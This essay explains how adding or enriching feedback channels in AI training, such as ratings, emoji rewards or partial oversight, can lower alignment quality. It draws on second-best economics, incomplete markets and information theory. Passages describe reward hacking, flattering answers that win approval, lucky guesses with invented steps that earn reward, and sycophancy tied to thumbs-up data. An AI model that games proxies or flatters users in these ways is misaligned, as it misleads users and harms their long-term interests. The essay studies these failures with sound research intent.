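# When making feedback channels more expressive can make aligned outcomes worse

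## What is a feedback channel, and how could adding one make an AI worse?

Feedback shapes much of the behaviour of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People, or programs standing in for people, judge an assistant's outputs. Software turns the judgements into a score, and training changes the assistant so that its later outputs score higher. A *feedback channel* is any route by which people's judgement reaches the training of an AI system, or the choice of which version to release. Examples include a thumbs-up button, a paid rater's choice between two answers, a written critique, an automatic test that runs a model's code, and an inspection before launch.

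All these channels together carry only part of what people care about, so developers keep adding more, reasonably expecting the system to improve. But a new channel can make the system serve people worse than before, even when the channel accurately measures something they value. Simple arithmetic shows that this is possible. It is harder to determine how often it happens in real training, and there is less evidence about that.

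### How judgements become behaviour

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers take a language model that can only continue a text and train it on example questions and answers until it responds like an assistant. Second, they show people several answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train another model, the *reward model*, to predict the choices. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Third, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

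Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write that last step as a formula. Training searches for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the reward model's score and E is an average over prompts and answers. D measures how far the model has drifted from π_ref, the version it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because developers do not fully trust r.

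Some developers replace human raters with another AI model, and for mathematics and programming they use automatic checkers such as unit tests. Commercial systems combine several sources of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trains ChatGPT, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers when choosing reward signals. It adds that the weighting of the signals shapes the model's final behaviour. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, such as 0.7 times a helpfulness score plus 0.3 times a safety score, and someone has to choose the weights.

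### What the score leaves out

Suppose people want an assistant's answers to be accurate, pleasant to read, and good for the user in the long run. Together these make up the *true objective*, which is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone measures it. Fact-checkers can report on accuracy, and a thumbs-up button mostly measures pleasantness. Nobody follows up with the user months later to find out how the advice worked out, so long-term benefit is a *missing channel*, something people care about that no feedback channel measures. Training therefore raises a *proxy*, the measured quantity that stands in for the true objective. *Alignment quality* is how well the resulting behaviour serves the true objective, and it can fall while the proxy rises.

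Long-term benefit is a realistic example of the missing item. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) attributes the problem to timing, because raters judge during the conversation and training then favours whatever wins immediate approval. It proposes collecting later ratings too. *RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment on the same problem. Participants used an assistant while deciding whether to buy something, rated their satisfaction immediately, and rated it again after learning about the outcome. When the assistant had been trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction dropped significantly at the second rating, and the immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well participants had actually done. When it had been trained on feedback given with some hindsight, the immediate ratings did track the actual outcome.

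Data from ordinary use points the same way, though less conclusively. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with distorted beliefs, value judgements that were not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. The researchers measured potential for harm, mostly without seeing what users did next, and they acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to Claude. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its own product between whether users like an answer in the moment and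 whether it is useful over the long term, and said it was working on measuring both.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that developers can close every gap. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, covering the ones they do think of takes engineering effort, and nobody knows how to build a working reward for some things people value. Some channels will stay missing, so the practical problem is how to choose rewards well without them.

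Strongly optimising an incomplete proxy tends to produce *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy in ways that lower the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if one way of behaving earns more than another by the proxy but less by the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. If only the attic earns a reward, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. Adding a channel that rewards the bedroom too removes this conflict, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

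### Three ways to add a channel

One way is to give raters a richer interface. A developer can replace the thumb rating with a five-point scale or invite raters to write down what was wrong. For the assistant, the developer might add separate boxes for accuracy and pleasantness. Such an interface is *more expressive* because raters can use it to communicate distinctions they couldn't before. The added detail matters only if training uses it, and often training doesn't. Lambert describes early work that collected raters' preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a binary signal to train the reward model. He also sees a risk that a more specific reward function may be easier for a strong optimiser to exploit.

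Another way is to keep the existing channels unchanged and add an extra reward signal to the sum. Products generate many signals that could be used, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, emoji reactions, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. OpenAI added thumbs data in this way to the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

*Partial oversight* means checking some behaviours or settings but not others. The assistant's developer might have doctors audit its medical answers while nobody audits its relationship advice. Wang and colleagues describe mathematical training in which a checker marks only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented steps earns the same reward as a sound derivation. Releases involve partial oversight too. In its 2025 account of ChatGPT's training, OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly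 covered direct harms by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. Stricter checking in one area might improve behaviour everywhere, or it might shift bad behaviour to unchecked areas.

### Why more feedback ought to help

The common-sense case for more feedback is strong. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on accuracy checks alone, and someone offers a thumbs-up signal as well. Give the new signal a weight of zero and the result is the old assistant. So the best assistant that anyone can build with both signals is at least as good as the best one that anyone can build with accuracy checks. In symbols, let Q(a, b) be alignment quality when accuracy has weight a and thumbs have weight b. Then

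max Q(a, b) over all a and b ≥ max Q(a, 0) over all a

because the right-hand side searches a subset of the options on the left. The argument doesn't need the new signal to be any good. The signal can be noisy or biased. Even one that reliably points the wrong way is useful to a developer who knows it, since the developer can give it a negative weight. Decision theory contains a theorem to the same effect, and OpenAI stated the practitioner's version when it wrote that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models.

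The inequality is correct, but it compares the best use of two signals with the best use of one. It therefore applies to a developer who adds a channel and *re-optimises*, which means resetting the weights of all existing channels when a new one arrives. If the developer leaves the existing weights as they were, the inequality does not rule out a worse outcome.

### Adding a channel with and without new weights

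For example, a user asks the assistant whether to put their savings into a weak business plan, and training has to favour one of three answers. The numbers below are invented, and the true objective is the unweighted sum of the three qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Pleasantness | Long-term benefit | True objective | Score on accuracy alone | Score with pleasantness at weight 1 | Score with pleasantness at weight ½ |
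|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 2 | 8 | 19 | **9** | 11 | 10 |
| Tactful | 8 | 6 | 8 | 22 | 8 | 14 | **11** |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 6 | **15** | 10.5 |

When accuracy is the only channel, the blunt answer scores highest and the user gets an outcome worth 19. If the developer adds a channel that measures pleasantness perfectly and gives it weight 1, the flattering answer scores highest and the outcome drops to 16. If pleasantness instead counts half as much as accuracy, the tactful answer scores highest and the outcome rises to 22. Any weight between ¼ and ⅔ would have the same effect. The users in this example really do value pleasantness at weight 1, but that is the wrong weight for training because the most pleasant answer does badly on long-term benefit, which no channel measures.

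The cleaning robot can go wrong in the same way even when no channel is missing. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. A reward for the kitchen alone is unhackable, since the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. Rewarding all three rooms equally makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, although the owner values the first at 2.5 and the second at 3. Skalse and colleagues give the equal-reward case, and the kitchen-only case follows from their criterion.

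Something close to this has happened in a real training run. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji. They added it to a mix that already had a helpfulness reward at weight 0.7 and a safety reward at weight 0.3. To see the trade-off, they kept those two weights fixed while raising the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.1 to 0.3. At the highest setting, helpfulness made up about 54 per cent of the total weight instead of 70. Live users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts to the middle version than to the baseline, and 28 per cent more to the version with the highest setting, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both. Optimising too hard for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These results don't prove that alignment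 quality fell, because the helpfulness and safety scores are proxies too, and Han and colleagues thought the middle version struck a healthy balance. The experiment also did not test whether a fully re-optimised mix would have beaten the baseline on every measure.

Re-optimising is also difficult. In the example of the three answers, a developer could not use accuracy and pleasantness scores alone to find the range from ¼ to ⅔. They would also need some evidence of long-term benefit, if only from a small follow-up study, because no channel measures it. Setting the new channel's weight to zero may not undo all the harm either. If raters take less care over each question when the form is longer, the accuracy data gets worse whatever weight the new answers receive.

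Good weights can also become outdated. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values L attributes of the world and a robot that optimises a proxy covering only some of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any such fixed proxy for long enough makes the person worse off without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and the neglected attributes must be able to fall a long way. The person does better if they can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at the margin. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the updates.

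### Two literatures and the join between them

Machine-learning researchers approach this question by studying proxies and reward hacking. Economists have studied similar questions for much longer: whether fixing one market failure helps while others remain, whether opening another market can hurt the people who trade in it, and what happens when an employer can pay for only some parts of a job.

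The part about jobs applies most directly to AI training, where one party also sets rewards and another responds to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used it to argue that a designer should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome unrewarded when other important outcomes cannot be rewarded. Wang and Huang (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treating AI training as an exact instance of the economists' model. One of their examples involves factual accuracy and user satisfaction.

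The results about markets apply less directly to AI training. They concern many traders with their own aims, whose trades move prices. A training run has no traders or prices, so calling a missing feedback channel a "missing market" is an analogy. A theorem about markets proves nothing about a language model until someone shows that training meets the theorem's assumptions. Even the comparison with employment is imperfect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an employee arrives with their own interests, which the contract has to work around, whereas the designer gives an AI system its goal. They argue that a conflict of interest arises anyway once the stated reward differs from what people want.

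## What do economists prove about fixing one failure while others remain?

By the early 1950s economists had a list of conditions under which competitive markets reach a *Pareto efficient* outcome, one in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. One condition is that every good sells for what it costs to make one more unit. No real economy meets all the conditions, so the obvious advice was for governments to fix the failures they could and accept the rest.

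Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others can lower welfare, and the best available policy generally violates them too. Economists call the best outcome limited only by resources the *first best*, and the best outcome when some failure can't be fixed the *second best*.

### Two taxes

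Suppose a government taxes tea and coffee, and many people will happily drink either. A tax on tea puts people off buying tea that they value at more than its cost, and that is a loss to society. Call the tea tax t₁ and the coffee tax t₂. A standard approximation of the total loss is

L = ½ (t₁² + t₂² − 2c · t₁ · t₂)

The taxes enter as squares because doubling a tax deters about twice as many purchases and also doubles the average loss on each. The last term is the interaction between the two taxes, and c is positive if the drinks are substitutes. The tea tax has already pushed some people into drinking coffee when they would rather have tea, and a coffee tax pushes some of them back to tea.

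Let c be 0.5, and suppose a treaty fixes the tea tax at 4.

| Tea tax | Coffee tax | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | **6** |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of L with respect to the coffee tax is t₂ − c · t₁, which is zero when t₂ is 2. The second-best coffee tax is therefore 2, with a loss of 6. A government that abolished the coffee tax on the principle that taxes distort would raise the loss to 8. If it could abolish both taxes, the loss would fall to 0, so the principle is correct when the government can apply it to both.

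Whether abolishing the coffee tax helps depends on its current level. Any coffee tax between 0 and 4 is better than none, but a tax of 5 is worse than none, and abolishing it would cut the loss from 10.5 to 8. The best policy also depends on the sign of c. If the second good were something people consume with tea, such as biscuits, c might be −0.5, and the best policy would be a subsidy of 2. If the two goods were unrelated, c would be 0 and the best second tax would also be 0, as in the first best. The government therefore needs to know how the two markets interact, which it can't learn by studying the coffee market alone.

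### The general proof

Lipsey and Lancaster's proof applies to much more than taxes. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, restates it without the economics, using three mathematical objects: a list of continuous variables x₁ to xₙ, an objective F to maximise, and a constraint G = 0 that limits which combinations of the variables are possible. In the economic version, the variables are quantities of goods, F is welfare, and G describes what the available resources can produce.

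Write Fᵢ for the change in F when xᵢ rises slightly, and Gᵢ for the change in G. At the first best, every variable satisfies Fᵢ = λGᵢ, where the number λ is the same for all of them. Dividing each of these equations by the last one gives the familiar conditions:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

In words, the rate at which people are willing to trade good i for good n equals the rate at which the economy can turn one into the other.

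Now suppose something prevents this for good 1. A monopolist, say, keeps its price above cost, so that

F₁ / Fₙ = k · G₁ / Gₙ, with k not equal to 1

Maximising F now involves two constraints, and the equation for each variable gains a term:

Fᵢ = λGᵢ + μDᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the effect of a little more xᵢ on the broken condition, that is, on the gap between F₁/Fₙ and k · G₁/Gₙ. The number μ measures what the broken condition costs at the margin, and λ takes a new value. If μ were zero, the extra term would vanish and every first-best condition would hold, including the one for good 1, which contradicts the assumption that k differs from 1. So μ is not zero. Dividing by the last equation again gives

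Fᵢ / Fₙ = (λGᵢ + μDᵢ) / (λGₙ + μDₙ)

This equals Gᵢ/Gₙ only if Dᵢ/Dₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, which nothing in the problem guarantees. In general, then, the other conditions must fail too. The D terms depend on how more of one good changes the value or cost of another, the effect that c represents in the tax example.

### How far the theorem reaches

This derivation doesn't involve markets. Lipsey and Lancaster noted in passing that their result concerns all maximisation problems, and Wiens argues that it could apply wherever people judge options by combining several criteria that trade off against each other. He suggests computer science as one such field. The earlier example of the assistant giving savings advice has the same general structure. Weighting accuracy and pleasantness at their true worth was a mistake because long-term benefit was unmeasured.

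The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem is about the rates at which quantities trade off, and that some quantities in the best achievable state may still have their ideal values. He therefore rejects the common reading that getting close to an ideal is pointless when the ideal itself is out of reach. The theorem also depends on the quantities interacting. If people care about several basic goods whose values simply add up, Schwarz thinks it plausible that the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal, as long as closeness is measured in those goods.

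Economists disagree about how governments should apply the theorem. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when officials know nothing about how markets interact, they should follow the first-best rules. The tax example shows why this is attractive. Suppose c is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. A second tax of 2 then produces a loss of 6 or 14, averaging 10, while a second tax of 0, the first-best rule, produces a loss of 8 either way.

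Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, replies that Ng's proof works only for an economy that began at the first best and was then disturbed somewhere else, and that no real economy fits this description. Real officials start from an arbitrary point, and Lipsey holds that if they know too little to tell which direction is better, they should leave things alone. He calls the original theorem purely negative, a warning against using first-best rules to guide piecemeal reform. He says he and Lancaster never meant that governments should do nothing until they have worked out the best policy for the whole economy.

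The arithmetic supports Ng only on the assumption that c is equally likely to be positive or negative. An official with any reason to think that people substitute coffee for tea would lean towards keeping some coffee tax. So the dispute is largely about how much ignorance to assume, and whether an official that ignorant can assign probabilities at all.

### Complete and incomplete markets

In the tax example, a single government chooses the remaining tax. A second group of results concerns economies where nobody is in charge and the failure is a missing market.

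The missing markets in this literature are mostly markets for risk. Suppose next year will bring drought, flood or ordinary weather. Economists call each possibility a *state*. An *asset* is a contract that people buy today for a payout next year, and the payout can depend on the state. A bond that pays 1 whatever happens has the payoffs (1, 1, 1), and drought insurance has the payoffs (1, 0, 0). By buying or selling these two, a household can shift income into or out of drought years, but it can't shift income into flood years without shifting the same amount into ordinary years. Flood insurance, with payoffs (0, 1, 0), would let it prepare for flood separately.

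Magill and Shafer (1991), in *Incomplete Markets*, call an asset structure *complete* if combinations of the available assets can produce every possible pattern of income across S states, and *incomplete* otherwise. Completeness therefore requires at least S assets, none of which is a combination of the others. Real economies fall far short of this. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, mention that people cannot insure their earning abilities and businesses cannot insure their profits.

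Complete competitive markets are Pareto efficient under the usual assumptions, but adding an asset to an economy with incomplete markets doesn't always bring it closer to efficiency. *On the Optimality of Equilibrium when the Market Structure is Incomplete* (Hart, 1975) contains an example in which opening a new market makes every trader worse off. A household can refuse to trade the new asset, much as a developer can give a new reward signal a weight of zero, but it can't avoid the price changes that result when everyone else trades it.

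### Three trading boxes

In *Information and Securities* (1987), which covers new information as well as new markets, Frank Milne and Hersh Shefrin explained results of this kind as cases of the second best. Their example has two households and three trading boxes. A trading box, or Edgeworth box, is a diagram whose sides show the total amounts of two goods and whose points show the ways to divide them between two people. Opening the first box to trade removes the gains from trade in the other two, and whether both households gain or lose depends on a single parameter.

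The story below has the same structure, with invented goods and numbers. Ann and Ben each represent many identical households, so no household can affect a price alone. Ann has plenty of food in summer and little in winter, and Ben has the reverse. Food can't be stored, and nobody makes loans. A meal is worth 1 to a household in its season of plenty and λ in its lean season, where λ is at least 1.

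The first box is a spring market in equipment, which doesn't exist at first. Ann owns a spare heater that Ben could use, and Ben owns a spare icebox that Ann could use. Both take months to install, so a swap is useful only in spring.

The second box is the winter market, where Ann sells Ben a load of spare firewood for food. The wood is worth 10 meals to Ben. Firewood runs slightly short, so competition among buyers pushes the price up to 10 meals.

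The third box is the summer market, where Ben sells Ann a block of ice on the same terms.

With the spring market shut, Ben gives Ann 10 meals in winter for wood worth 10 meals to him, so he neither gains nor loses. Ann is short of food then, so the meals are worth 10λ to her. In summer their roles reverse, so each household gains 10λ over the year. The trade in wood and ice substitutes for the missing loan market because it moves food to whoever is hungry.

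Then the spring market opens. The heater would give Ben warmth worth 12 meals, and he would need no firewood. Without it, he would get warmth worth only 10, even if firewood were free. So he trades his icebox for Ann's heater, since neither is any use to its current owner, and Ann agrees for the matching reason. The other households do the same. When winter comes nobody wants firewood, and when summer comes nobody wants ice. Each household now gains 12 over the year, and no food changes hands.

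| Value of a lean-season meal (λ) | Each household's gain, spring market shut | Each household's gain, spring market open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | −8 |

The change is 12 − 10λ. If hunger matters little, the new market helps both households, and once λ passes 1.2 it hurts both.

Nobody has made a mistake. Ann may foresee that the firewood trade will collapse, but if she alone kept her heater, firewood would still be worthless and she would have no icebox.

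Suppose instead that a loan market opens together with the spring market, and households can promise 10 winter meals in return for 10 summer meals. Each household then gains 12 from the new equipment, gives up 10 meals in its season of plenty and receives 10 in its lean season. The total is 2 + 10λ, which is always 2 more than the original 10λ. As with the two taxes, repairing only one failure may not help, even though repairing both does.

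Hara (2010), in *Pareto Improvement and Agenda Control of Sequential Financial Innovations*, cites a second example of universal harm, published by David Newbery and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984, in which two regions with risky harvests begin to trade with each other. Suppose each region's harvest is 80 in a bad year and 120 in a good one, and its consumers always spend 100 on the crop. Without trade, the price rises when the harvest fails, and the farmers earn 100 every year. If the regions trade, and one always has a bad year when the other has a good one, the total harvest is always 200 and the price is always 1. A region's farmers then earn 80 in a bad year and 120 in a good one, because price changes no longer insure them against bad harvests. Farmers who dislike risk respond by planting less of the risky crop, so its average price rises, and in some cases consumers end up worse off along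 with the farmers.

### How prices do the harm

When one person's trade affects others only by changing a price, economists call the effect a *pecuniary externality*. In the standard view, such effects don't make markets inefficient. If Ann sells more firewood and the price drops, other sellers lose exactly what buyers gain.

That view depends on complete markets. Suppose household h sells a quantity z of some good in state s (a negative z means that it buys), and the price there changes by a small amount dp. Let m be the value to the household of a little more income in that state. Adding up over all the states, the price changes alter the household's welfare by

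Σ m · z · dp

In every state, households' total sales equal their total purchases. With complete markets, households trade income between states until they all place the same relative values on it. One household's loss from a price change is then another's gain, measured in a common unit, so a price change cannot hurt everybody. If some markets are missing, households' relative values stay different. A price change may then hurt every household, because each may lose money in the states where it needs money most and gain money where it has plenty.

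The story of Ann and Ben fits this pattern, although its price changes are large. When the firewood price collapses, Ann loses 10 meals in her lean season, worth 10λ. When the ice price collapses, she saves 10 meals in her season of plenty, worth 10. The net effect is 10 − 10λ, which is negative whenever λ is above 1. The icebox is also worth 2 more to her than the ice it replaces, so the total is 12 − 10λ.

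Lee and Zeckhauser found the same kind of inefficiency in a model where people choose what to produce and no new market opens. Half the people produce good X, half produce good Y, and everyone wants both. There are two equally likely states. The X producers can make up to 2 units in the first state, 1 in the second, or any mixture, and the figures are reversed for the Y producers. Without insurance, everyone hedges by shifting some effort to the state in which they are less productive. Each person's expected utility is then 1.2091, but it would be 1.2106 if everyone hedged a little less.

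The gain comes through prices. When all the X producers make more in the first state, X becomes cheaper there, which shifts purchasing power from the X producers, who are well off in that state, to the Y producers, who aren't. No individual takes this into account, because one person's output doesn't change the price. With other numbers, Lee and Zeckhauser found that everyone would instead gain from taking less risk. So an economist who knows only that markets are missing can't tell whether people are taking too little risk or too much.

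The inefficiency in their first example is also small. With their utility function, moving from 1.2091 to 1.2106 is worth about as much as having 0.25% more of both goods. Magill and Shafer wrote in 1991 that, as far as they knew, nobody had estimated how large such distortions are in real economies.

### How general the harm is

Two theorems from the 1990s show that Hart's result doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. Elul (1995), in *Welfare Effects of Financial Innovation in Incomplete Markets Economies*, considered economies with more than one consumption good and sufficiently many states that people can't insure against. In almost every such economy, at any equilibrium, we can find a new asset that would move households' utilities in any direction we choose, so some asset would make everyone worse off.

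Cass and Citanna (1998), in *Pareto improving financial innovation in incomplete markets*, put a number on "sufficiently many". Let S be the number of states, I the number of assets that already exist, and H the number of households. Then S − I measures how incomplete the markets are. Their condition is

S − I ≥ 2H − 1

With two households the right-hand side is 3, so an economy with two assets needs at least five states. With ten households it is 19, and the same economy needs at least 21 states. When the condition holds, for almost every choice of endowments and tastes there is an *open set* of assets, each of which can hurt everyone. A set is open if small enough changes to any member leave it inside the set, so a harmful asset stays harmful when its payoffs change slightly. If two assets are added together, S − I need only be at least H + 1, which is 11 for ten households.

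The condition gets harder to meet as H grows, since a million different households would require about two million uninsured states. Hara describes H as the number of types of trader, so the condition is easier to meet if many people are alike, and Cass and Citanna offer a method for reducing a varied population to a manageable number. Still, the theorem applies to economies with far more risks than assets and not too many kinds of people, and doesn't cover an economy that lacks only one or two markets.

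### Assets that help everyone

Each of these theorems allows for gains as well as losses. Elul's asset can move utilities in any direction, including up for everyone. Cass and Citanna's condition guarantees an open set of assets that can make every household better off and another that can make every household worse off. Their title refers to the improvements, and their summary mentions the harmful assets in brackets. Citing the theorem only to show that new markets are dangerous leaves out that, under the same assumptions, a well-chosen new market benefits everyone.

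A stronger positive result holds for economies with only one consumption good. Elul (1999), in *Welfare-improving financial innovation with a single good*, proved that at any equilibrium of almost every such economy with incomplete markets, adding some new asset makes every household better off. The proof uses an asset that every household wants to trade but that leaves the prices of existing assets unchanged. Each household can then still afford what it bought before, so if it chooses something else, it must like the new choice at least as much.

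In an economy with one good and two periods, adding a new asset can't make everyone worse off. This follows from Peter Diamond's 1967 proof that the equilibrium of such an economy is *constrained efficient*, which means that no rearrangement using only the existing assets could make everyone better off. Suppose a new asset did make everyone worse off. The old arrangement would still be possible, since people could leave the new asset alone, and everyone would prefer it. The new equilibrium would then not be constrained efficient, which contradicts Diamond's result. Some households may still lose because the new asset changes the prices of existing ones.

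The argument fails with two or more goods. After the assets pay out, people trade the goods with each other at prices that depend on who holds what. Returning to the old arrangement would require restoring the old prices, which no household can do by itself. This later trade doesn't occur when there is only one good. Diamond's result also fails with three or more periods, as Lee and Zeckhauser report from Hart's work, because people can then trade the assets again before the end.

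Hara showed that an economy with one good and two periods can move from no assets to complete markets by adding S assets one at a time, without making any household worse off at any step. As in Elul's proof, each new asset leaves the earlier prices unchanged, so every household keeps its existing options and may gain new ones. The result holds for any number of households, but it requires the right assets in the right order. If an economy already has an arbitrary collection of assets, Hara's theorem doesn't guarantee that another can be added without harming anyone.

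Hara also considers a game in which a single innovator proposes assets and every trader has a veto. Despite the vetoes, the innovator can always reach the set of markets that suits him best, because he can choose a sequence of proposals in which no step gives any trader a reason to object.

### Some harmful asset, or a typical one?

The theorems of Elul and of Cass and Citanna prove that a market in some new asset would hurt everyone. They don't measure how large the set of such assets is, and an open set can be tiny. Nobody has derived from these theorems the much stronger claim that a new market will probably hurt everyone.

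By a rough estimate, a new asset chosen at random would rarely harm every household. If each of ten households were equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, the asset would harm all ten about once in a thousand times and help all ten just as often. Real gains and losses are not independent, since a price fall that hurts the seller helps the buyer, but this mostly makes unanimous losses less likely.

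Mixed results are probably much more common. Hara finds that in one-good economies with many consumers of varied tastes, a sequence of new assets can avoid hurting anyone only if it leaves existing prices unchanged. An asset not designed to do this will usually move some price, and then some people lose while others gain.

Balasko and Kawamura (2013), in *Is risk good for saving?*, numerically studied a two-period model in which some savers have no need to share risks. They found that adding risky assets to riskless ones made every household better off in a set of economies too large to dismiss as a special case. The model is too specific to show what a typical asset does, but the result is evidence against a general presumption that new markets do harm.

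## When does better information do harm?

A feedback channel is more like a source of information than a market, and there is a much stronger theoretical guarantee for information than for markets. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that a single decision-maker who uses information well is never worse off for having more of it. Better information can therefore do harm only when one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

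### One person deciding alone

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release an update that is equally likely to be good (worth +4) or bad (worth −6). Releasing it untested is worth −1 on average, so the developer shelves it and gets 0. The developer is then offered a test that correctly identifies whether the update is good or bad with a known probability.

| Accuracy of the test | Average value of an update that passes | Best rule | Expected payoff |
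|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.5 | Shelve every update | 0 |
| 80% | +2 | Release if it passes | 1 |
| 100% | +4 | Release if it passes | 2 |

The 55% test doesn't help the developer, but it does no harm because the developer can ignore it. A developer who released every update that passed would lose 0.25 on average.

Blackwell's definition of "more informative" explains why this works for every decision. Signal A is more informative than signal B if someone who sees only A could produce B by adding noise. The 80% test, for example, is the perfect test with one verdict in five flipped at random. Anyone who has A can therefore add the noise, follow the rule they used with B and do exactly as well as before. Blackwell also proved the converse. If neither signal is a noisy version of the other, each is better for some decision, so neither is more informative for all purposes.

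### An employer who can commit to a contract

Economists have a similar guarantee for an employer and a worker who want different things. Suppose a farm's harvest succeeds only if the worker makes an effort and the weather is fine, and the weather is fine half the time. The owner can't see effort. A wage w is worth √w units to the worker, effort takes away 1 unit, and the worker leaves if the job is worth less than 2 units overall. If the owner sees only the harvest, the cheapest contract that motivates effort pays 16 for a success and 4 for a failure, or 10 on average. Part of that pay compensates the worker for bearing the risk of bad weather.

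If the owner also has a weather record, a wage of 9 is enough, cut to 1 only if the harvest fails in fine weather. A diligent worker never suffers the cut. The worker cannot affect the weather, but the record still helps because it shows whether a failed harvest is evidence of idleness.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out exactly when an extra signal improves a contract. Let f(x, y) be the probability of result x and signal y, and let fₐ be the change in that probability when effort rises slightly. If the worker's utility from a wage is U(w) and the employer doesn't mind risk, the best contract satisfies

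1 / U′(w) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, y) / f(x, y)

The ratio fₐ/f measures how strongly an observation points to effort, and λ and μ are constants. The best wage depends on y if the ratio varies with y for a given result x; otherwise, the employer should ignore y. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that a standard textbook calls it one of the field's few general results, and that researchers have used it to judge whether chief executives' pay leaves out useful signals. According to *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014), Frøystein Gjesdal made the link to Blackwell, which is that hidden effort costs the employer less under a set of signals that is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

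All this depends on the farm owner being able to commit. The owner announces the wages before the worker chooses how hard to work, and can promise to disregard any signal.

### News that arrives before people can insure

Nobody makes such a promise for a whole market. In 1971 Jack Hirshleifer published an early example in which accurate public news leaves people worse off because it arrives before they can insure each other. An invented case with two households shows how this happens. Each household's utility is the logarithm of its consumption.

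One household will have 9 meals in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and the other will have the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Without a forecast, the households agree to pool their food, and each eats 5 meals either way. If a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the household with 9 meals has no reason to share. Each household then faces an even chance of 9 meals or 1. Its expected utility is ½ ln 9 + ½ ln 1 = ln 3, the same as from 3 meals for certain.

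A forecast that is right with probability q causes part of this harm. The prospects of the household it favors are then worth 1 + 8q meals and the other's 9 − 8q, and each can still insure at those odds. Before the forecast, each household's position is therefore equivalent to having √((1 + 8q)(9 − 8q)) meals for certain.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Value to each household, in certain meals |
|---|---|
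| 50% (no information) | 5 |
| 75% | 4.58 |
| 90% | 3.84 |
| 100% | 3 |

Each improvement in the forecast makes both households worse off. Neither would lose anything if they signed the insurance contract before the forecast came out. The example also leaves out the usual reason people want forecasts, which is so they can plant different crops or store water.

### News about risks that have no market

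When some risks have no market, early news can also help people share the remaining ones. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, separate the harm from the benefit in an example with two households and two assets. Two independent shocks, A and B, each move income from one household to the other. The assets let the households share most of the risk from shock A and none of the risk from shock B.

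The table applies their formulas to chosen numbers. A shock of size s that the households can't share lowers each household's welfare by s² units, and the assets remove 90% of that loss for shock A.

| News before trading | Loss if A has size 3 and B has size 1 | Loss if A has size 1 and B has size 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Reveals shock A | 9 | 1 |
| Reveals shock B | 1 | 9 |

News of shock A stops households from insuring against it, as in Hirshleifer's example. But it leaves only shock B uncertain, and two assets are enough for households to insure fully against B. The news hurts both households if A is the large shock and helps both if B is. News of shock B always helps, because households couldn't insure against B anyway and can now use the assets to insure fully against A.

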